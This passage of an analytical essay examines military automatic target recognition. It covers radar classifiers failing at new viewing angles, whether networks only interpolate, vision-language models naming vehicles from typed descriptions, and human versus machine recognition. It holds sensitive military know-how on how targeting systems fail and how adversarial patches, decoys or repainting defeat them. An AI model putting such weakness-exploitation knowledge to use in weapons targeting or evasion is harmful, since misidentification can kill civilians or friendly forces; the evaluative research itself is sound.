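Besides the ground, other collection conditions can also serve as cues in place of the vehicle. Shaya's other experiments concern the depression angle, or how steeply the radar looks down. In the standard MSTAR test, the training and test images differ by only two degrees. An aircraft on a real mission may have to view targets at angles much further from those in its reference library.

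ATRNet-STAR has images at 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. Shaya trained networks on all 14 possible selections of one, two or three of these angles and tested them on the angles left out. Every network trained on 230 images per vehicle, regardless of how many angles they came from. Average accuracy was about 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% when it was 30 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83% and 89% on new images at that angle.

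Training on more angles did not help. At a gap of 15 degrees, networks averaged 57.9% with one training angle and 56.3% with three. When tested on vehicles at 45 degrees, networks scored 71.0% if all 230 training images were taken at 30 degrees, and 63.9% if the 230 were split between 15 and 30 degrees. Shaya adds that more angles might help if there were plenty of data for each.

Extra training data from one angle seems to help little at angles far from it. Liu and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt on about 600 images per vehicle at 15 degrees. It scored 63.2% at 30 degrees, against 54.6% for Shaya's network, but both scored about 22% at 60 degrees.

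The size of the gap is only a rough guide, because results at a 15-degree gap ranged from 37% to 73%. Models did worst when tested on the steepest view. Shaya suggests that the radar shadow, the layover and the brightest reflections change fastest at steep angles, but has not tested this. Shadow length doesn't fit that explanation, because on flat ground it changes most at shallow angles. It equals the vehicle's height divided by the tangent of the depression angle, so a vehicle 2.5 metres high casts a shadow of 9.3 metres at 15 degrees, 4.3 at 30, 2.5 at 45 and 1.4 at 60.

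The last experiment comes closest to what an intelligence service would face. Such a service has images of most vehicles from most angles, but of a few new or rare vehicles from only one. Shaya imitated this by training on 30 of the 40 vehicles at two angles and on the other ten at only one, then testing at the angle those ten lacked. Shaya rotated the groups so that each vehicle was among the ten once.

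| Gap between the two angles | Accuracy if no vehicle has images at the test angle | Accuracy on the missing ten if the other 30 have them | Accuracy on the other 30 | Images of the missing ten that get one of the other 30 names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15° (30° and 45°) | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% | 26.4% |
| 30° (15° and 45°) | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| 45° (15° and 60°) | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% | 89.5% |

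Improving the library for 30 vehicles made the network worse at recognizing the other ten. At the largest gap, accuracy on those ten fell from 22.4% to 9.0%, and the network gave 89.5% of their images the name of a vehicle that the library covered at that angle. Picking from the 40 names at random would have done so 75% of the time. About 98% of the wrong answers for the ten vehicles were names from the well-covered group.

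This is another shortcut, and the loss formula explains it. No training image taken at 60 degrees was labeled as one of the ten missing vehicles. Ruling out those ten labels for images taken at steep angles is therefore correct for every training image, and a network that learns to do so lowers its loss. When a missing vehicle then appears at 60 degrees, the network excludes the correct label.

An operator would have trouble noticing this, because the system would be right about most vehicles at that angle and would show a newly fielded rocket launcher as a familiar lorry. Shaya calls such answers "confident", but the study reports only the names the network chose, not its confidence scores, so it is unclear whether a low score would have given some warning.

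As a simple safeguard, Shaya proposes passing an image to an analyst when its angle is far from those of a candidate vehicle's reference images. The system always has these angles, so it can calculate the gap. Checking only the vehicle that the network chose would miss nearly all of these errors, since that vehicle usually has reference images at exactly the right angle. Checking every vehicle on the list would catch them, but because ten of the 40 have no reference images near that angle, it would also send the analyst every image from that angle, including those the network gets right. The candidates need to be narrowed down, but the network's own ranking is a poor way to do it because the network has learned to leave out the vehicles that lack reference images at that angle.

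## Interpolation, generalisation and targets described in words

Shaya's networks did badly when identifying a vehicle at an angle missing from that vehicle's training images. The third premise of Jatho and Kroll's argument offers a general explanation, that a classifier cannot generalise beyond the patterns in its data. Critics of deep learning often express this mathematically by saying that a network "only interpolates", meaning that it fills the gaps between its training examples and is useless outside them.

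The charge that automatic target recognition only interpolates is false if "interpolate" is used in its exact sense. Weaker versions of the charge hold up better, at least for classifiers with a fixed list of labels. Critics have a harder time making the case against vision-language models, because an operator can describe a target to these models in words.

### The convex hull

Draw some dots on paper and stretch a rubber band around them. The area inside the band is the convex hull of the dots. In any number of dimensions, a new point x lies in the convex hull of the training points x₁ to x_N if it is a weighted average of them:

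x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines a model as interpolating when a new point lies in the convex hull of the training data, and as extrapolating when it doesn't. A radar image of 128 by 128 pixels is a point with 16,384 coordinates, one for the brightness of each pixel. It lies in the hull only if some weighted average of the training images reproduces it exactly.

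They cite a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988. Pick N training points and one new point at random, evenly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that the new point lies in the hull tends to 0 if N is below 2^(d/2)/d, and to 1 if N is above it. For 50 dimensions the threshold is 2^25/50, or about 671,000 points. For 16,384 dimensions it is 2^8178, a number with 2,462 digits. The MSTAR training set has 3,671 images, which would be enough for about 33 dimensions. (The theorem describes a limit, so the figures for 33 and 50 dimensions are approximate.)

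Real images don't fill a ball evenly, but a simpler argument is enough for MSTAR. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that a new point will almost never lie in the hull if there are more dimensions than training points. The MSTAR images span at most 3,670 of the 16,384 dimensions, so their hull is like a flat sheet of paper in a room, and the grainy noise in any new radar image moves it off the sheet.

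Single pixels lead to the same conclusion. If a new image comes from the same distribution as the training images, each of its pixels has one chance in 3,672 of being brighter than that pixel in every training image. With 16,384 pixels, a new image has four or five such pixels on average. Just one puts the image outside the hull, because a weighted average can't exceed the largest value in it.

Networks that correctly classify 99% of the MSTAR test images are therefore extrapolating on nearly all of them. The strict definition is also useless as a warning, because it counts both a tank seen from two degrees lower and a tank covered in snow as extrapolation. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that data of high intrinsic dimension require extrapolation even when the conditions stay the same.

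### Distance from the training data

A critic can reply that interpolation should not be judged in pixel space. Suppose a team images a vehicle on a turntable every ten degrees and then tests the network at five degrees. Most people would call that interpolation, since the new angle lies between two old ones. But as the vehicle turns, its image follows a curved path through pixel space, and a straight line between two points on that path misses the part of the path between them.

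Balestriero and colleagues anticipated this objection and looked for interpolation inside a trained network that had reduced each image to 512 numbers. They used a million training images from ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. When they kept ten of the 512 numbers, chosen at random, 90% of the test photographs lay in the hull. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepted these facts but tried to recover the curved path. Bonnasse-Gahot trained small networks to classify handwritten digits and tiny colour photographs, then used a second network to compress the 128 numbers in each classifier's last hidden layer to 16, 8, 4 or 2 and reconstruct the original 128 from them. Four or eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and in that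 compressed space nearly all the test images lay in the hull. Whether a network interpolates therefore depends on the space used to measure it.

With 16 numbers, about half of the test images lay in the hull, so Bonnasse-Gahot could check whether being inside it mattered. It was an unreliable guide to whether the network was right, and the distance to the nearest training image was a better one. An image far from any training example was at risk of being misclassified even inside the hull, while one just outside the hull but close to an example was fairly safe.

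Critics can therefore defend the claim that a classifier becomes less accurate as images get farther from its training data, measured in the network's learned representation. A test team could check this by freezing an ATR network, collecting images in new conditions, sorting them into ten groups by distance from the nearest training image, and comparing the network's accuracy on each group. If the network were as accurate on the farthest group as on the nearest, the claim would be wrong for that network.

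I expect most current ATR classifiers to fail such a test of independence from their data, because accuracy fell steeply as the angle gap grew in Shaya's experiments, although those experiments measured distance in degrees.

 Bonnasse-Gahot's evidence comes from small networks and two simple datasets.

Distance can also fail as a warning, because it is measured in the network's own representation. If the network places a decoy close to its training images of T-72s, the distance will be small even though the answer is wrong.

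### Local and broad generalisation

The other defensible version concerns the range of conditions a system can handle. Chollet distinguishes degrees of generalisation in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). **Local generalisation** means handling new examples from a known distribution, given a dense enough sample of it. His example is a classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photographs after training on many similar ones. **Broad generalisation** means handling a wide category of tasks and environments without further human help, including situations the system's creators could not have foreseen. An example would be a robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee.

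In these terms, premise 3 is the claim that ATR classifiers generalise locally but not broadly. Chollet also distinguishes what is new only to the system from what is also new to its developers, which affects what counts as evidence. If developers add pictures of snow to the training set and the detector then finds tanks in new pictures of snow, it has generalised only locally.

To refute the claim, outsiders would have to freeze a system and then choose conditions that neither it nor its developers had met, such as a new paint scheme in a new country with improvised cages on the turrets. Accuracy would have to hold without retraining. The ATRNet-STAR results support the claim for narrow classifiers, because accuracy fell sharply in new scenes even though the vehicles were the same ones as in training.

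The boundary between local and broad generalisation is vague, since Chollet gives no number for a dense enough sample. It also lets defenders of these systems argue that a model trained on a large part of the world's pictures will meet fewer things that are far from its training data. Chollet objects that unlimited data let developers "buy" skill, which hides how well the system itself generalises. That objection matters a great deal for measuring intelligence but less to an army, which can use skill gained this way as long as the data cover whatever the enemy fields next.

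### From a typed description to a label

Vision-language models buy skill on this scale. Many of them build on CLIP, a method that OpenAI published in 2021. Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, explain how it works:

1. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length (512 in one common version). The software scales both lists to length 1.
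2. It multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The result is the cosine of the angle between the lists, and a higher value means a closer match.
3. In training, the software compares every image in a batch with every caption. It adjusts the encoders so that true pairs score higher and false pairs lower.
4. In use, an operator types several descriptions. The text encoder converts each one, and the software picks the description that best matches the image.

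The training loss for image i is −ln(e^(Iᵢ·Tᵢ/t) / Σⱼ e^(Iᵢ·Tⱼ/t)), where Iᵢ is the list of numbers for image i, Tⱼ is the list for caption j, and t, called the temperature, controls how much small differences count. Each caption has a similar term, with the roles of images and captions swapped.

Step 4 does not require a labelled image of the target. The description "a tracked vehicle with a metal cage over its turret" can match the right picture if the training captions covered tracks, cages and turrets separately. The operator can also change the list of targets in seconds, whereas a conventional classifier would need new images and retraining.

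But in this design the answer still has to come from the list. Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.31 with "tank", 0.24 with "lorry" and 0.17 with "tractor", and t is 0.07. The formula gives "tank" 67%, "lorry" 24% and "tractor" 9%. If the operator deletes "tank", the formula gives "lorry" 73% for the same image.

An open-vocabulary detector makes this comparison for many regions of an image, so it can also locate the described object. *Modality-Aware Feature Matching in Visual and Vision-Language Applications* (2025) describes one design, GLIP, which treats a class name as a phrase and looks for the region that fits it. Such detectors now do fairly well on unusual everyday objects. *VL-DINO* (2026) reports that its detector, without training on LVIS, a benchmark with many object types, reached an average precision of 40.2 out of 100 on it. The score on the rare types was 41.8, so rarity in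 the benchmark did not visibly reduce precision.

Chatbots that accept images use a different last step. An adapter converts the image encoder's output into a form that a language model can process, and the model then writes an answer word by word. It can name something that no operator has listed or that doesn't exist.

### Shells on an airfield and vehicles at five kilometres

Draper, an American engineering laboratory, tried the first approach in an Office of Naval Research competition. A drone flew about eight metres above an airfield and photographed unexploded ordnance. According to Draper's *Finding Novel Targets on the Fly*, the team described each type of ordnance in a sentence. They described a 155 mm artillery shell as bullet-shaped and olive to brown, with yellow markings. The system found most of the ordnance but had some difficulty telling similar types apart. The article gives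 no accuracy figures, so it is better evidence that the method can work than of how well it works.

Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models*, tried the chatbot approach on military vehicles. Their detector received only the word "vehicle" and drew boxes around whatever fitted. They then cut out each box and asked a general model to name the contents. The test set had eight classes of vehicle at ranges from one to five kilometres. The best results came from giving the model a list of labels and telling it to describe the vehicle before choosing:

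| Range | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 km | 73.6% | 73.7% | 72.5% |
| 2 km | 73.5% | 70.4% | 66.1% |
| 3–5 km | 36.4% | 32.8% | 30.7% |

Nobody had trained these models for the task, and picking one of eight classes at random would give 12.5% accuracy. If the figures are right, they are strong evidence against the claim that a machine can only name what its developers trained it to name.

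There are reasons to be careful with these results, though. In the version without a list, the models often used unofficial names, so the researchers accepted the most frequent keyword in the answers for each class. If a model had called most of the armoured carriers "truck", that rule could have counted "truck" as correct.

The scores are also strangely regular. On a set of synthetic desert images, simulated rain lowered the accuracy of all 13 models in the no-list version by between 2.96 and 3.03 percentage points, although their accuracy without rain ranged from 11% to 64%. Separate measurements of 13 models would rarely show such similar drops. The paper also lists scores for CLIP with step-by-step reasoning, although CLIP can't generate text. Someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the exact percentages.

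In one of its examples, GPT-4o labelled a tank in a badly degraded image "boat", and the explanation mentioned a curved hull and the surrounding water. A reader would find that explanation sensible, so an answer with reasons attached is not much safer than a bare label unless someone can check the reasons against a better image.

### What "never seen" means

Researchers call these tests "zero-shot", meaning that the model received no labelled examples for the task, but its training data may still have included the objects. The internet has many captioned photographs of T-72s, and a model trained on a large part of it has probably processed thousands of them. Naming a T-72 in a new photograph may then be local generalisation from a very large sample.

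A fairer test of the premise would use a vehicle that first appeared in public after the model's training ended. Testers would write a short description, mix images of the vehicle with images of its closest look-alikes, and compare the model's accuracy with and without the description. If the description let the model tell the new vehicle from the look-alikes at long range and in bad weather, the premise would be false for that model. If the description made no difference, the critics could say the model was still matching old patterns.

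No public test of this kind seems to exist for the leading models of late 2026, and even the newest models in Ranasinghe's study date from 2024. The nearest evidence concerns other objects. *FIKA-Bench* (2026) reviews several studies and concludes that multimodal models remain unreliable at distinctions within a category, such as between bird species. In *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious*, Dahou, Huynh and colleagues (2025) asked models how one object in an image differed from the similar objects around it, for example in colour, size or shape. GPT-4o scored 47.6 out of 100 on natural photographs and 89.2 on simple computer-made patterns. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o, so these scores are mostly of historical interest, but an operator needs a model to have this skill when a description has to distinguish two similar vehicles.

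### Radar images and the shortage of captions

Draper's description of a shell would be of little use with a radar image, which doesn't show colours such as olive, brown or yellow. People describe objects as they look to the eye, but the brightness of a radar image depends on how surfaces and corners reflect microwaves.

Underwood, McKechnie and Collins (2026) identify two obstacles in *Preserving the Manifold*. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned photographs, whereas a leading radar model in their comparison had only about 430,000 image-text pairs. Retraining on such a small set also damages what the encoders have already learned. They therefore left both encoders unchanged and trained only a small network to connect them. The radar encoder had already been trained on radar and optical images of the same places, which linked it indirectly to the words people use for those places.

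On a test with eight types of land cover, the system's first choice was correct for 66% of the images, compared with 34% using CLIP's own image encoder. Retraining the text encoder as well reduced accuracy to 10%. The results are encouraging for a small amount of data, but an image could have several correct labels, and telling forest from farmland is much easier than telling a T-62 from a T-72.

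Ramirez and colleagues adapted LLaVA-NeXT, an open model that answers questions about images, to identify vehicles by training a small set of added parameters on 3,112 MSTAR images. The best version named the target correctly in 98% of the test images. All 11 target types were in the training set, so the result shows that a language model can do well on the standard benchmark but does not show whether it can identify a new target.

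They then trained the model to write short captions, such as one that calls the T-72 a tracked medium main battle tank. About 98% of its captions were right. But when they asked whether a vehicle was wheeled or tracked, or whether it was amphibious, the model nearly always repeated a whole caption instead of answering. It still had its original parameters, and so presumably the ability to answer such questions, but the added parameters pushed every response towards the training captions, in effect making a general model into a narrow classifier with longer labels.

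The version from the end of the first experiment also named vehicles that don't exist, including a "D-72", apparently a mix of D7 (a bulldozer) and T-72. A conventional classifier can't make that mistake, because it can only choose from a fixed list. An invented name might even be useful, since an operator who knows the vehicles would notice it at once, whereas a T-72 labelled "T-62" would be harder to spot.

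Several groups have built models specifically for radar. *SARVLM* (2025) reports accurate target recognition and classification without task-specific examples. *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the published results of 115 models, 40 of which work with language. The language models built for radar did not significantly outperform those trained on a mixture of satellite data, which the paper attributes largely to the shortage of public, labelled radar images. It also concludes that researchers have not tested the radar models enough on fine-grained target recognition or on data from outside the training domain. Those are the two abilities in dispute, so the critics' premise has not yet been properly tested for radar.

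### From missed objects to misplaced boxes

New conditions can also change the kind of mistake a model makes. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) tested 11 small models that find people in images. Three were conventional detectors with fixed classes, three were open-vocabulary detectors, and five were vision-language models small enough to run on a device such as a drone's computer.

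The models located 83% to 100% of the people in ordinary photographs and 28% to 91% in street scenes filmed from a moving car. On the street scenes, five of the eight models that take a text prompt scored 87% to 91%, compared with 66% to 76% for the conventional detectors. But two of the vision-language models fell to 51% and 28%. Training on language seems to help some models with new scenes, but not all.

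Liang and colleagues then added to each person a printed-looking patch calculated to make the model miss that person. On familiar kinds of photographs, the vision-language model InternVL3-2B then drew no box in 57% of cases and a misplaced box, on neither the person nor the patch, in 1%. On the street scenes, it drew no box in 5% of cases and a misplaced box in 30%. Two of the open-vocabulary detectors changed similarly, while the conventional detectors still failed mostly by drawing no box.

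The finding concerns only people, small models and images altered by an attacker, and the errors were in location, not in naming. Nobody has shown that a large model will misidentify tractors as tanks in snow. The finding does show that a model can fail less often in new conditions, as InternVL3-2B did, and still produce more wrong answers that look correct.

Liang and colleagues consider a misplaced box more dangerous than a missing one, because a missing box signals to the system that something has gone wrong. That is true in their test, where every image contained exactly one person. In a search of open country, no box is the normal result, as it was when Maven missed tanks, so it doesn't signal an error. But a misplaced box is clearly worse for a drone that steers towards whatever is in the box.

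### How much of the premise is left

For narrow classifiers, most of premise 3 holds in its restated form. They do generalise to new images, so "only interpolates" is wrong, but they do so reliably only near their training data. The developer who collects the images decides what "near" covers, and an enemy can move a target outside that range by repainting it.

The claim that general models "cannot generalise beyond those patterns" is too strong. Draper's system found ordnance described in a sentence, and general models named many military vehicles without being trained for the task, even allowing for doubts about the exact scores. Their remaining weaknesses differ by sensor and task. They have done worse at long range, on thermal images and on look-alikes, and there is little evidence either way for radar. Better models may remove some of these weaknesses, so the premise can now be judged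 only for a particular model at a particular date.

General models also narrow the gap between the classifier and the recruit, who could use an instructor's warning the same afternoon. An operator can now type that the enemy has put T-72 barrels on another vehicle. Someone who knows about the barrels still has to provide the warning, and nobody seems to have publicly tested whether a model can apply it to a blurred shape three kilometres away.

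## Human recognition under the same tests

In their second premise, Jatho and Kroll say that people generalise beyond the situation in front of them. They also say that human recognition and a target-recognition algorithm are "neither equivalent nor directly comparable". These claims are hard to reconcile, because finding out whether people generalise better than machines requires giving both the same images and marking their answers in the same way. The two studies that Jatho and Kroll cite did this.

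### Distorted photographs and fresh ones

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three networks on everyday photographs degraded in twelve ways. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise to limit further processing in the brain. The observer then clicked on one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or knife. Most of the twelve experiments had only five or six observers, but the observers gave 82,880 answers in total.

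People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People did better on the other ten distortions, by a little for low contrast and by a lot for noise, blur and rotation. With strong noise, one network answered "bottle" almost every time, whatever the picture showed, while people's answers stayed spread across the categories.

The researchers then trained new networks on distorted images. Each network trained on a single distortion beat people by a wide margin on that distortion. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than guessing on uniform noise, which makes every pixel randomly lighter or darker, though the two look much alike to a person. Training a network on eight distortions while leaving out one kind of noise hardly helped. Its accuracy on the missing kind was 11% to 14%, compared with 6% for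 guessing and over 70% for a network trained on that noise alone.

Jatho and Kroll report this fairly, although they write that the improvement never carries over to another distortion. In the experiment, it carried over slightly in a few cases.

Their other source, *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020), used no artificial distortion. Five people labelled 2,000 photographs, choosing from 1,000 classes. Half the photographs came from ImageNet's original test images and half from a newer set that other researchers had collected by closely following the same procedure. The labellers, all co-authors, had trained for two months. They could consult a written guide and 100 example pictures per class, and typically took 26 seconds per photograph. An answer counted as correct if it named any listed class that was in the picture.

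| | Original images | Fresh images | Original, objects only | Fresh, objects only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, a standard network | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |
| FixRes, the best network | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Labeller A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Labeller B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Labeller C | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Labeller D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
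| Labeller E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |

FixRes was trained on a billion Instagram pictures. It scored 3.6 points higher than labeller A on the original images but 1.5 points lower on the new ones. I know of no better evidence for the critics' suspicion that such models learn as if from flash cards, because people noticed nothing strange about the new photographs.

Five authors are a small and unusual sample, and three of them had reviewed the test images more than six months earlier. The other two had never seen the images and still beat the best network on both sets.

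The labellers also had some sense of their own uncertainty, as the second premise says, and spent longer on the hard pictures. On those that took them a minute or less, labeller A's accuracy rose from 91.9% to 97.6%, while FixRes improved by less than one percentage point.

The study's results on similar animals favour General Murray, though. The participants did worst at telling these apart, especially the 118 breeds of dog. All five missed the same ten pictures, which showed nine dogs and a monkey. Telling a T-62 from a T-72 is probably more like telling two terrier breeds apart than telling a cup from a nail, and flash cards test this kind of fine distinction from memory.

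How well people do also depends heavily on practice. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), which allowed five guesses per image, an annotator who had trained on 500 images had an error rate of 5.1%, and one who had trained on 100 had 12.0%. The 5.1% became widely quoted as the human score, although it came from one person. Jatho and Kroll object to a chart in a 2019 White House report that showed machines overtaking people in 2015, and call that milestone distant and still unreached. "Distant" was too strong even in 2022, because the best network in their source was within two points of the best labeller on the original images.

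### Larger training sets

Some of the same researchers had published a more mixed result, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), eight months before the essay appeared. They tested 90 people and 52 networks on 17 sets of altered images, again showing people each image for 200 milliseconds. The best networks were now more accurate than people on 12 of the sets. People were still more accurate on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred images, and pictures that gave one object the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin.

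The amount of training data made the biggest difference. Networks trained on 14 million to 940 million pictures did much better than similar ones trained on about a million. Noisy Student, one of the networks trained on more pictures, beat people by a large margin overall.

*LAION-C* (2025) addresses the possibility that these networks did well only because they were trained on more kinds of distortion. Its benchmark uses distortions chosen to be unusual even on the web. By a standard statistical measure, its images lie at a distance of about 70 from a large web collection, compared with about 40 for the older benchmark. The best models still matched or beat the human observers, on some distortions by a wide margin.

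So the second premise is out of date for distorted photographs and the best general models. I would hesitate to extend that to radar, because even the radar foundation model SARATR-X was trained on far fewer images than those models were. If more data closed the gap, a radar classifier is probably closer to the networks of 2018 than to those of 2025.

### Whether the mistakes fall on the same images

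Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on different pictures. Researchers measure the overlap with a quantity called error consistency:

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e)

Here o is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and e is the share expected if their mistakes are unrelated. For accuracies p and q, e = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). κ is 1 if the two fail on exactly the same images and 0 if their mistakes overlap only as much as chance predicts. Correcting for chance is necessary because two observers who are each 95% accurate will agree on at least 90% of the images even if they never share a mistake.

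In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, for example, the better annotator failed on about 76 of 1,500 images and the network GoogLeNet on about 102. Both failed on 30 of the same images, compared with about five if their mistakes had been unrelated. They agreed on 92.1% of the images and would be expected to agree on 88.8% by chance, so κ is about 0.3. Some images were evidently hard for both, but most of the mistakes were made by only one of them.

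In the 2021 experiments, Geirhos and colleagues found that people tended to fail on the same images as other people, and networks on the same images as other networks, even when the networks had very different designs. Errors overlapped much less between people and networks. More accurate networks made more humanlike mistakes only on the five image sets, out of 17, where the best networks did not outscore people. On sketches, a few networks trained on very large datasets shared more errors with people than with standard networks.

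Two later papers use the 2018 data to study the direction of confusions, meaning whether an observer mistakes lorries for tanks more often than tanks for lorries. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) and *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (2026), which covers 18 networks, both conclude that people and networks differ in their patterns of confusion. Much of this evidence comes from older networks, so it doesn't settle how the leading models of late 2026 behave.

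*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) reports that those newer models make fewer recognition errors than their predecessors when they describe photographs. In one of the remaining errors, Google's Gemini described a lamp as a second gun.

For aided recognition, different mistakes are good news. Suppose a gunner and a classifier each misidentify 10% of vehicles. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same vehicle only 1% of the time, and in most of the remaining cases a disagreement will show that something is amiss. If they fail on the same vehicles, the gunner's check adds nothing. (This assumes that he makes up his own mind before he sees the label.)

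A person is likely to be a better check on a classifier than a second classifier is. Geirhos and colleagues report that two different networks trained on the same data shared more mistakes than two identical networks trained on different data, possibly because the first pair had learned the same shortcuts. Two contractors who both train on MSTAR may therefore sell the Army classifiers that make many of the same mistakes.

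### What a fair comparison requires

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, warns against reading too much into a difference in scores. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when someone tests it. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float, so poor control of their hands explains the dropping better than ignorance does.

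A gunner can fail a flash card test because he has forgotten a vehicle's designation, even though he can still recognize the vehicle. A classifier is at a disadvantage because it has to choose a label. Networks label certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" with high confidence, which seems less bizarre once people are given the same choices. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the networks' labels for such images, the people agreed with the networks more often than expected by chance.

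This is relevant to the fourth premise as well as the second. Some of the "baseless guidance" that Jatho and Kroll describe comes from the list of permitted answers. A gunner who had to choose from ten names would also give baseless guidance about a vehicle that wasn't on the list. A fair card test would let both the gunner and the machine answer "none of these".

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, describe a small-scale experiment that resembles the flash-card dispute. The task was to tell drawings with a closed outline from drawings whose outline had a gap. People were right 88% of the time and a network 99.95%. This happens to be close to the scores Jatho and Kroll invented for their tank, 88% for the trained human and 98% for the machine.

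Then the researchers changed the drawings without retraining the network. It coped with curved outlines and extra edges, but its accuracy fell almost to chance when they changed the colour or thickness of the lines. People scored 91% with white lines instead of black. Another network, which could use only small patches of each drawing, got close to 90% on the original task, so a network could do well without following the outline.

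Under their checklist, researchers state which conditions a result is meant to cover and test it under those conditions. For Murray's gunner, that would mean adding cards with new paint, netting and bad weather after he and the algorithm had finished training.

The checklist also includes testing people and networks under matched conditions, which can make an apparent difference between them disappear. Earlier research had found that people recognise an object in a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks below a critical size, when their accuracy drops sharply, whereas networks get worse gradually. But the earlier researchers had selected the patches by testing people. When Funke and colleagues selected patches by testing a network, its accuracy dropped sharply too.

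Firestone's example of a difference between people and networks that remains under fair testing is judging whether two shapes are the same. People find this trivial, but nine networks performed at or near chance. The researchers who tested them suspected that the task needs feedback like the brain's. Funke and colleagues concluded that feedback might not be necessary, so even this difference may be less fundamental than it seemed.

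Fairness of this kind matters most to psychologists, who want to know whether two systems work alike. An army wants to know which system will name the vehicle correctly, so it should test each with whatever it would have in the field. A gunner would have several seconds, a thermal sight and a moving picture. Limiting him to 200 milliseconds would be fair to the network, but the army would learn very little from the result. Geirhos and colleagues note that people might well have scored higher with more time.

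Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, thinks the human side of these comparisons gets too little scrutiny. He uses "anthropofabulation" to describe critics' bias of measuring machines against an exaggerated idea of what people can do. Critics say, for example, that a network needs millions of pictures while a child learns from one, but Buckner replies that ten minutes with a new toy could give an infant tens of thousands of training examples, because each new angle counts and the brain replays experiences during sleep. Similarly, the gunner had been looking at vehicles for about twenty years before he saw his first card.

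The second premise is open to this charge because it lists what humans can do but not how often they fail. But Buckner's defence of networks does not address the critics' main point, since he explicitly sets aside the question of whether networks can transfer what they learn to radically different tasks or images.

### Trained observers in the field

People's record of identifying real vehicles is not reassuring. In the 1991 Gulf War, nine American Abrams tanks were destroyed, seven of them by friendly fire. Some friendly fire comes from confusion about where units are rather than from misidentifying a vehicle, and we can't calculate an error rate from this count because nobody knows how many vehicles the gunners identified correctly.

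Rates from tests are easier to interpret but apply only to the test. Bloomberg, comparing soldiers with Maven, reported that the soldiers identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, so they erred about one time in six. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) argue in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* that studies comparing people with machines should measure the people rigorously, and military comparisons could benefit from this advice.

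The best-known case in the machine's favour is a single episode from Project Maven. According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed, after 40 seconds, a shepherd walking into view. When the team ran Maven on the same video, the software detected the man in less than a second. Manson, who calls him a farmer in Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), says the strike was called off in time. She adds that the software found a person in hiding faster than a human did, and sometimes picked out Marines in a battle quickly enough to confirm that they were safe before a missile strike.

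Forty seconds is a long time with a missile ready, and I see no reason to doubt that software can be much faster at this. It examines the whole of every frame, while an analyst has to decide where to look and was presumably watching the target. A detector doesn't even have to be good to be quick. If it finds a man in only 10% of frames, and its misses are independent, it has a 96% chance of marking him at least once in the first 30 frames, or one second. (In real video, neighbouring frames are similar and misses tend to come together, so the true figure would be lower.)

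False alarms build up in the same way. A detector that wrongly marks a bush in one frame in 1,000 does so almost twice a minute. The accounts of the shepherd don't mention how often Maven marked people who weren't there, and the team already knew that this video contained someone. A proper comparison would use many hours of video, most of it with nobody in it, and record delays and false alarms for both analysts and software. The software also only detected a person. The reason to stop was that he was a shepherd, which the software did not work out.

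### Comparing a gunner's 90% with an algorithm's 95%

Most of the differences between people and machines in these experiments are a matter of degree. Machine accuracy on distorted images has changed with the amount of training data, and the overlap between human and machine mistakes has also changed with it on some kinds of image. The loss of accuracy on new photographs is also only a few points, though that is enough to determine whether people or machines score higher.

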